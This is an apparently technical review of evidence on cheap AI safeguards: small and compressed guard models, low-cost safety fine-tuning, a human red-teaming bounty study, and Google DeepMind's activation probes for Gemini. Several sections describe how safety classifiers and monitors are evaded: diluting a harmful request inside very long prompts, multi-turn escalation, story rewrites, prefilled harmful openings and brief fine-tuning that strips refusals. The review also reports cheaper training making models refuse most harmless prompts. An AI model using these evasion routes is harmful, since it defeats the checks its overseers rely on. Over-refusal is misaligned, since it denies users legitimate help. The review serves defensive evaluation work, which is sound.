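Young found the smaller guard more accurate in both the Llama Guard 3 family and Google's ShieldGemma family. ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% and the 9B version 54.7%. Young suggests that smaller guards may be less prone to overfitting.

For Llama Guard, the threshold is an equally good explanation. The 1B version caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and the 8B version caught 21.8%, but the 1B version also flagged far more harmless prompts. Each was tested at only one threshold, so it is unclear which would catch more harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate.

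The threshold explains less of the ShieldGemma result. The two versions passed almost the same share of harmless prompts, 94.3% and 95.9%, yet the smaller one caught 44.9% of harmful prompts and the larger one 32.2%. But ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the instructions around each prompt. It ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, and that difference is much larger than the model's lead over the 9B version.

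Alibaba's Qwen3Guard shows the effect of the threshold more directly because it has two settings for controversial content. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The multilingual scores below come from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), and the scores on English answers come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025).

| Qwen3Guard size | Multilingual, loose | Multilingual, strict | English answers, loose | English answers, strict |
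|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.6 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| 4 billion | 86.8 | 79.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| 8 billion | 87.1 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 80.5 |

On the multilingual test, the largest guard leads the smallest by 4.5 points in loose mode and trails it by one point in strict mode. Switching the 8B guard between modes changes its score by 8.2 points, more than a thirteenfold increase in size does in either mode. The technical report's averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, but a developer with live traffic has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers.

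Comparing guards at the same false alarm rate can reveal differences that F1 hides. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard of 395 million parameters with one of about a billion that writes out its reasoning before each verdict and uses roughly a hundred times as much compute. The small guard had an F1 score of 82.9, and the reasoning guard had 82.1. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the small guard caught 44.8% of harmful prompts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The gap arose mainly because the reasoning guard's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which made its threshold hard to adjust finely.

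Na also trained the same billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning and got almost identical F1 scores, both about 81.4. Either reasoning does not help with this task or, as Na suggests, the benchmarks are too easy for it to make a difference. The small guard needed only the first 512 tokens of each text to match the reasoning guard, because most public benchmark prompts are short or make their purpose clear early. Such benchmarks would not show that a guard fails on long inputs, a weakness some probes have.

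### Quantised and pruned guards

Developers can also compress a guard by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. Meta combined both with distillation in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024). It cut the network from 16 layers to 12, narrowed the layers, stored most parameters in 4 bits and kept only the 20 output tokens that the guard needs. The compressed guard took up 0.4 gigabytes instead of 2.8 and ran on an ordinary phone.

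In English, the compressed guard scored slightly higher than the uncompressed 1B version, with an F1 of 0.904 against 0.899, and raised fewer false alarms. Its F1 also improved in Portuguese, from 0.798 to 0.844. But in French, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.873 and false alarms rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. In German, F1 barely changed, but false alarms more than doubled, from 6% to 13.5%. To keep a similar F1, the compressed guard must also have caught more harmful German text, so it had become stricter rather than just worse. The test was Meta's own and included no attacks.

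Small guards can have similar gaps without any compression. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its compact guards came within 1.3 points of WildGuard on one set of prompts, but that larger guards were clearly better at judging answers and at handling languages other than English. A developer who reads only the English prompt score would miss both gaps.

Research on compressed chat models gives a reason to test compressed guards under attack as well. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that pruning shifts the direction in a model's activations that governs refusal, while quantisation leaves it largely intact, and so judged quantisation the safer method. However, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a quantised Qwen3-4B complied with more unsafe requests, although its truthfulness held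 up better. They also constructed attack text that worked on the quantised model but had no effect on the full one, so the weakness was not inherited. Guards are often fine-tuned language models and could be open to the same kind of attack, but this experiment did not include one.

### Separating size from everything else

Most comparisons of small and large guards vary more than size. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.4 points of the best guard tested, while ShieldGemma-27B, the largest, scored only 69.6. *Poly-Guard* (2025) likewise found a 3B Granite Guardian ahead of a 5B one. These results show that a small guard can beat a large one, but they are weak evidence about the effect of size because the guards also differ in training data, design or threshold.

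A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of model size. Lee and colleagues trained four sizes of the HarmAug student on the same data. Average F1 rose with size, from 0.644 at 71 million parameters to 0.678, 0.709 and 0.736 at 435 million. Design mattered too, because a 494-million-parameter student built on a different kind of model reached only 0.691.

Above that range, the gains seem to shrink. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) gave a 300-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model nearly the same training and found no significant advantage for the larger one on two datasets. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guards on input formats absent from their training. Its 4B and 8B versions did only marginally better than its 0.6B version. The 4B version did much better than the standard guard the team built it from, so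 the new training method helped far more than the extra parameters did.

These are all static tests. Sharma and colleagues, who fixed the false alarm rate and used disguises absent from training, did find that larger guards protected better, so a benefit of size may appear mainly on harder inputs. But size alone does not protect a guard. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran twelve kinds of text attack against two 8B versions of Llama Guard, whose accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 35%. Adding small modules, trained on 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples, raised accuracy under attack to between 66% and 100% with less than 0.1% more parameters, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text to between 92% and 94%. The study included no small guards, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

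Benchmark comparisons show only that very small guards score lower than larger ones with the same design and training data, and that beyond a few hundred million parameters, training often matters more than size. To attribute a loss of protection to size, a developer would have to train one design at several sizes on the same data, set every version to the same false alarm rate, and test them all on unpublished prompts. Even then, the result would hold only for attackers who do not adapt to the guard.

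## Before-and-after experiments on lighter safety fine-tuning

Developers can also cut the cost of training the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually test such a method by counting a model's harmful answers before and after training. Some cheap methods made models safer and at least one made them less safe, but few tests included an attacker who adapted to the newly trained model.

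### Where the savings come from

Full-scale safety fine-tuning uses tens of thousands of examples or human ratings and adjusts every parameter. Some recent methods need only a few hundred examples.

Other methods adjust fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each of the model's original weight matrices, W₀, unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank, r, and trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the full 16.8 million.

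Developers can also distil refusals from a safer model by training their own model on its written answers to harmful prompts. They don't need the safer model's output probabilities, so this works even with commercial models for which those aren't available.

Finally, developers can collect safety data mainly in English and hope that the refusals carry over to other languages, but often they don't. A harmful prompt is more likely to get past the refusals when it is translated, especially into a language with little text online, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*.

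### Refusals only a few words deep

Models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The team then tested versions of these models without safety training, supplying the first words of each answer. When the answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, refusals are rarely followed by help, and the models had already learned this pattern.

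Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the trained and untrained models gave to each token of harmful answers, and found much larger differences at the first few tokens than later on. Standard training does little to prevent this, because people don't write example answers that start to help and then refuse. If developers instead reward a model for its own answers, one that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

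A refusal benchmark normally lets the model choose how its answer begins, so a model with shallow refusals passes. Supplying the first few words of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. Further training also weakened refusals, with just six update steps on 100 harmful examples raising Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Both chat models had received their developers' normal safety training, so cost-cutting does not explain their shallow refusals. Shallow refusals are still a problem for anyone cutting costs, because a method that teaches only the opening words of a refusal can get the same benchmark score as one that teaches more. Qi and colleagues trained for deeper refusals by adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the refusals harder to bypass. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess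 a request before deciding how to respond, and finds that this changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment instead of mainly at the first tokens.

### Refusals copied from a safer model

Zhang and colleagues tried to make three small open models safer in many languages, but the training made two of them less safe. OpenAI's o1-mini answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection. The team then trained the three models on those answers for two epochs, using LoRA with a rank of 16.

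The team then tested the students on MultiJail, a benchmark of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The table gives the jailbreak success rate, the share of all prompts that drew an unsafe answer. The last column comes from a later experiment that used only part of the training data.

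| Student | Before training | After, main run | After, all runs | After, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.8–21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.2–8.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.7–13.9% | 5.9% |

The rises in unsafe answers for Gemma and Qwen were highly significant across five runs each. Llama's rise was not significant (p ≈ 0.73). In three of its four runs, though, the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because more answers were invalid. Gemma became less safe in every group of languages. Even in the group with the most text online (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 16.9%.

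MultiJail is a static benchmark, and anyone who ran it before and after the training would have seen the damage to Gemma. The damage was harder to see in the training figures. The loss on held-out examples, which measures how well a student reproduces o1-mini's answers, levelled off or began to rise only after two epochs, when the team stopped training. A developer who checked only whether the students had learned to imitate the teacher could have concluded that the method worked.

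The jailbreak rate can also mislead when a model can barely answer in a language. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid, which don't count as successful jailbreaks. After training, Qwen gave fewer invalid answers in Swahili and more unsafe ones, so part of its earlier safety in that language was just an inability to answer. Llama's invalid answers in Javanese halved after training, but most of the difference became safe answers.

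Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may add to one another:

1. **Boundary examples.** Many of o1-mini's answers were not plain refusals but careful discussions of a sensitive subject, such as whether Hitler had any good ideas. Training on these may blur the line between safe and unsafe answers. A second model classed 33.1% of the answers as boundary examples and 57.2% as simple refusals.
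2. **Amplified weaknesses.** The teacher itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts, and the students may have exaggerated its faults.
3. **Forgetting.** Training on a narrow task can erase what a model learned earlier. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, by between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points.

The team directly tested only the first cause. When they trained the students on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than before any training, and Gemma's rise shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. This is good evidence that the content of the teacher's answers caused much of the harm. It doesn't cleanly separate the first cause from the second, because training on simple refusals alone also leaves out the remaining 9.7% of answers, which include any unsafe ones from o1-mini.

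The same experiment is evidence against forgetting as the main explanation, although the team calls forgetting the most significant of the three. The students' safety improved, but their mathematics scores stayed about as low as before. If forgetting had caused most of the safety loss, both should have recovered together. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether students trained only on short refusals began to refuse ordinary questions.

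LoRA does not seem to be the cause, because Gemma's jailbreak rate still rose to 19.8% when the team adjusted all of its parameters instead. The rate also rose in some larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B, although Qwen3-14B's rose by less than a percentage point. The team tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters and relied on one automated judge. In a sample of 300 answers, that judge marked 150 as unsafe and people marked 136, a difference far too small to explain Gemma's result.

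### Cheap methods that did better on fixed tests

Zhang and colleagues trained their students on text the teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with 100 harmful prompts and no outside teacher.

They first compare a model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing. Adding that direction to the activations at every token produces a version of the model that refuses nearly everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?" This version serves as the teacher. To avoid passing on its excessive refusals, SafeSteer compares student and teacher only on a set S of 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each position in its answer,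 the student minimises:

Σ over v in S of pₛ(v) × log[pₛ(v) / pₜ(v)]

Here pₛ(v) and pₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token v. The training doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary, so the model should keep its other abilities.

The results were good for the two Qwen models and modest for the two Llama models. Averaged over seven safety benchmarks, the share of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. It fell from 5.3% to 4.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. None of the four refused more than 4% of harmless instructions afterwards, and their general abilities changed little. However, a rival method that used the full training set lowered the share of harmful answers to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, with about the same general ability, so using less data did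 sacrifice some protection on that model.

SafeSteer also depends heavily on choosing the right 50 tokens. When Li and colleagues chose them from answers by the unmodified Llama-3-8B, the list filled with line breaks, and training taught the model to insert blank paragraphs instead of refusing. Harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. As with MultiJail, a static test was enough to reveal the failure.

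Two studies of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, found that a small part of a safety dataset can be about as effective as the whole. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal through a model's reasoning. In poorly protected models, the signal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens. Training on the 1.7% of examples with the largest drops improved safety about as much as training on all of them.

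Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to summarise the answer they would give, check the summary against safety rules and only then reply. They reasoned that a disguised request may look innocent while the answer to it does not. Training on a random 500 of their 80,426 examples gave results comparable to training on the full set.

LoRA can work with even fewer parameters than Zhang and colleagues trained. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used rank-1 LoRA to teach three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept more of their reasoning ability, possibly because refusing depends on very few directions inside a model, so a small correction is enough to teach it. The method was less effective on ordinary instruction-following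 models, so developers can't assume it will work on every type of model. If such a small change can add refusals, an attacker with access to the parameters might need only a small change to remove them, though this study did not test that.

### Models that refuse too much

Lighter safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as one of the soft-prompt formulas did. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA training on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. A 3-billion-parameter model refused at least 90% of these harmless prompts after training.

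Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) explain in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* how distillation can cause this even when the teacher behaves well. They trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, to match a teacher, Qwen3-8B, on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Training that compared the two models token by token moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's on both kinds of prompt. Training that compared whole answers made the student refuse nearly all of the harmless prompts, although the teacher refused 17.5% of them.

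The problem is that the second method rewards the student for choosing openings after which the two models agree. In effect, it replaces the teacher's probability for each next token v with one proportional to:

pₜ(v) × exp(−D(v))

D(v) measures how much the student and teacher would differ over the rest of the answer if the answer continued with v. D is small after a refusal opening, because refusals are short and formulaic, and larger after a helpful opening, because helpful answers can continue in many ways.

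Suppose the teacher refuses with probability 0.2 and answers with probability 0.8, and that D is 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after a helpful opening. The weights are 0.2 × e^−0.5 ≈ 0.121 for refusing and 0.8 × e^−5 ≈ 0.005 for answering, so the method pushes the student to refuse 96% of the time, although the teacher refuses 20% of the time. Strauss and colleagues saw the same excess of refusals with a pair of Gemma models. Both Qwen students refused more harmful prompts after training, so the failure of one of the two methods showed up only on the harmless half of the test.

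### Tests with an attacker who adapts

Most of this evidence comes from fixed prompts.

| Study | Main saving | Safety test | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100 harmful training prompts | Seven benchmarks | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | Small student model | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts | No |
| Yin and colleagues | 1.7% of the safety data | Direct and disguised prompts | No |
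| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | LoRA with a rank of 1 | Two sets of harmful questions | No |
| Cao and colleagues | 500 of 80,426 examples | Several jailbreak methods | Yes, an automated one |

Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because, they argue, developers need other defences against them, such as separate classifiers. That is reasonable, but it means their finding covers only direct requests for harmful things.

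One of the attacks Cao and colleagues used was PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's replies. The test was made easier because the training data also contained prompts that PAIR had written against another model. A random sample of 500 training examples would include about 20 harmful ones of this kind. *EASE* (2025), a low-cost method for small models, also used PAIR in its tests.

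*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test, using human attackers, of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after extra training. The training was meant to make the model follow a developer's instructions, such as keeping a password secret, when a user's instructions conflict with them. It was not meant to cut costs. During the training, an attacking model kept revising its prompts against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini.

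The team then paid 127 people to attack the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor, which was a second copy of the model that checked each reply. The attackers could refine their attempts as often as they liked. For most combinations of system and task type, those who succeeded split a $510 bounty, so attackers had a reason to keep working on the hard combinations.

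| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| Retrained model | 52 | 11.7% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

Attackers tried harder against the retrained model and still succeeded about a third as often, which is much stronger evidence of improvement than a higher benchmark score. The original model had already resisted 98–99% of the prompts in one static test of password extraction, yet attackers broke more than a third of the tasks against it. This happened because they made about 33 attempts per task, and about 1.5% of individual attempts succeeded.

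A developer could test a cheaper form of safety training in the same way, by giving the attackers the original and cheaper versions with the same tasks and bounties. It would be harder to judge whether an attack on refusal training had worked. Most tasks in this study concerned simple rules, such as never printing a certain word, which a short program could check.

On fixed prompts, Guo and colleagues found that monitors and similar additions did little for the retrained model and sometimes made it less robust. With the monitor in place, successful attacks by people fell from about 31 to 19, though this could be chance. But when the team trained an attacking model specifically to beat the system, the monitor clearly slowed that model's progress. A developer with only the fixed-prompt results might well have removed the monitor to save money, and lost this protection.

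## Tests on changed inputs: probes, long prompts and model updates

Researchers can change the inputs in a known way to look for differences that don't show up in a standard test. For example, they can make the inputs much longer or update the model whose activations a probe reads. In one such test at Google DeepMind, a probe caught short attacks nearly as well as a guard that uses far more compute, but it missed almost nine in ten long attacks.

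### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models a developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values.

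One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. Both versions fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%.

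D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The fall in the average is ordinary distribution shift, which hurt all 50 models. The wider spread comes from underspecification, and a model's standard score did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Some changes had much less effect on the spread, such as altering the brightness, which gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

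A developer who replaces a guard with a cheaper one usually changes its design or training data as well as its seed, so the two have more ways to differ than if only the seed had changed. Guard models did differ on Young's new prompts, but those prompts changed in several ways at once. The DeepMind study separates the changes.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions about programming and computer security. The expensive option was a Gemini model that read each prompt and judged whether it was harmful. The cheaper option was a probe on Flash's activations, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

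The team deliberately left several kinds of input out of the training data:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless prompts from ordinary use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
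| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | No | No | Yes |

The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. To make long prompts, the team added code from public repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations, xⱼ, by a list of learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

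score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ

An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into yⱼ, and then computes a weighted average:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here v·yⱼ measures how harmful a token looks, and exp(q·yⱼ) sets how much that token counts in the average. The probe learns both q and v. DeepMind's version adds up several such averages, called heads. For each design, the team trained 100 copies with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set, which it also used to choose the threshold.

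### What the overall error hides

The table gives results for the main guards. The first five columns of figures are miss rates, the sixth is a false alarm rate, and the last is the team's weighted average of all its test errors.

| Guard | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks | Long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
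| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Mean probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
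| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

The attention probe's miss rate on short attacks was only 1.4 percentage points higher than Flash's. On long attacks, the probe missed 87.88%, while Flash missed 6.06%. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen a very large saving for a small loss of protection.

The problem also occurs outside probes. Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper Gemini model, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The larger Pro model missed about twice as many attacks as Flash, both short and long, although it also raised fewer false alarms.

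The overall error makes the attention probe's failure look small. Its 3.53% is only about 1.5 points above Flash's 2.04%. Real attacks are rare and false alarms annoy ordinary users, so the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The attention probe raised almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, which made up for much of its failure on long attacks. (The overall errors here are the reported ones, and the published weights and error rates are not enough to reproduce them.)

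An earlier weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic fifty times as much as a missed attack, which hid the failure. With thresholds chosen for that weighting, the attention probe missed 92.21% of long attacks and Pro missed 13.42%, yet both had an overall error of 0.94%. Flash missed only 6.06% of long attacks but had a higher overall error, 1.32%. Kramár and colleagues dropped this weighting because it led to very high miss rates, and published results under both weightings.

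### How a long prompt dilutes a short attack

Adding harmless text around a harmful request changes the average token score, even if the request stays the same. Suppose a request has 200 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The attention probe in this example gives each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one, which corresponds to a difference of 5 in q·yⱼ. The last column shows the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

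| Prompt length in tokens | Mean probe | Attention probe | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | −0.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 900,000 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 5.0 |

In this example, the attention probe works at all the prompt lengths in its training data. At 900,000 tokens, the harmless text carries about 97% of the total weight, and the probe fails to flag the prompt. A probe that gave harmful tokens a hundred times more weight would still flag it. But both probes would do well on short prompts, so training on short prompts does little to favor one over the other, a problem known as underspecification.

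Separate guard models can also fail on long inputs, even though they read the text directly. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards on harmful requests padded with harmless text. WildGuard-7B caught 86.36% of them at about 250 tokens, 13.73% at 4,000 and 0.09% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, about 40% of its outputs were invalid, which explains part of the drop. The detection rate of the larger GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell much less, from 83.73% to 68.91%.

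*LongGuard* attributes the losses partly to dilution and partly to length itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) isolates dilution by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones. The language models it tested also found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the harmless text grew.

### Three repairs

The first repair is to replace the overall average with a maximum. DeepMind's rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result as its score:

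score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the token's harm score and αⱼ is its attention weight. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower this maximum. Although the probe saw no long prompts in training, it missed only 3.03% of long attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attacks, matching Flash.

However, the longer a prompt is, the more likely its maximum score is to be high by accident. If one harmless window in a million scored above the threshold, and windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. The rolling-window probe flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, while the plain attention probe flagged almost none. A probe that used the highest-scoring single token for each head missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic also averages its probes' scores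 over a sliding window, so that one unusual token cannot trigger an alarm.

DeepMind also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design missed 4.76% of long attacks. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling-window result because the search used some long prompts to compare designs, although the probes were not trained on them.

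Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also works. Its miss rate on long attacks fell to 1.34%, and it had the lowest overall error of any probe in the study. But training cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory and have to be loaded repeatedly. This cost arises only in training, so it may still be small compared with the cost of running a large guard on all traffic. Once the training data includes long prompts, however, the long-prompt test no longer measures how the probe handles an unfamiliar kind of input. The probe still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of rewritten ones.

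The third repair is a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. A cascade of the rolling-window probe and Flash had a lower overall error than either alone. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the cost as roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. The small gain in accuracy is much less certain than the large saving, because the error ranges overlap widely and the team chose the best settings using the test data.

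As in other cascades, an attack that the first stage confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the larger model. The plain attention probe would therefore be a poor first stage for long prompts, even with Flash as the second stage.

### Weaknesses that remained

The multi-turn attacks began with innocent or ambiguous questions and gradually became malicious. Flash missed 13.51% of them and the rolling-window probe missed 26.25%. Only 41 of the 3,175 prompts used to train the probes were multi-turn attacks. Another way to improve probes is to end each prompt with an instruction to classify the input. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that this consistently helps probes detect malicious inputs, but does not test multi-turn conversations.

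Attacks were harder still to detect when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short one as a story containing the same request. The rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of these, about twice Flash's rate. Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, so an automated judge checked whether the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

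The paper calls this adaptive red-teaming, but the final version gave the attacking model only one attempt and no feedback. The team had first let the attacker revise its prompt over ten turns and found that ten fresh first attempts worked better, so this attacker gained nothing from feedback. It could still often succeed by repetition. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. We can't tell from this result how much a skilled person would gain from feedback, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

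The rolling-window probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash. The cheaper probe therefore protected better than Flash against longer inputs and known jailbreaks, but worse against multi-turn conversations and rewriting. DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

### Updating the model under a probe

Updating the main model also changes a probe's inputs, even if users' prompts stay the same, because those inputs are the model's activations. Developers can keep the old probe to avoid collecting new labels and retraining, but it may no longer work.

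Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tried to measure this risk in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (ICLR 2026). They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models, where an embedding is the list of activations at the last token, scaled to a length of 1. They then kept the classifier fixed and added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update.

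Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a change in direction of about 1°, ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss this failure.

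In one version of the test, the noise was larger than this description suggests. The team added an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of an embedding's 896 entries. The total length of that noise is about σ × √896, or 0.6 when σ is 0.02. This is large relative to an embedding of length 1, and turns it by about 31°.

The figure of 1° fits another version, in which the team added the same short vector to every embedding. But that shifts every comment's score by nearly the same amount, so it should leave the order of the scores, and therefore the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. The paper reports a drop to near chance for this type of noise too, which is hard to explain.

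Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently and that the size of the change in production is unknown. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens after a real update.

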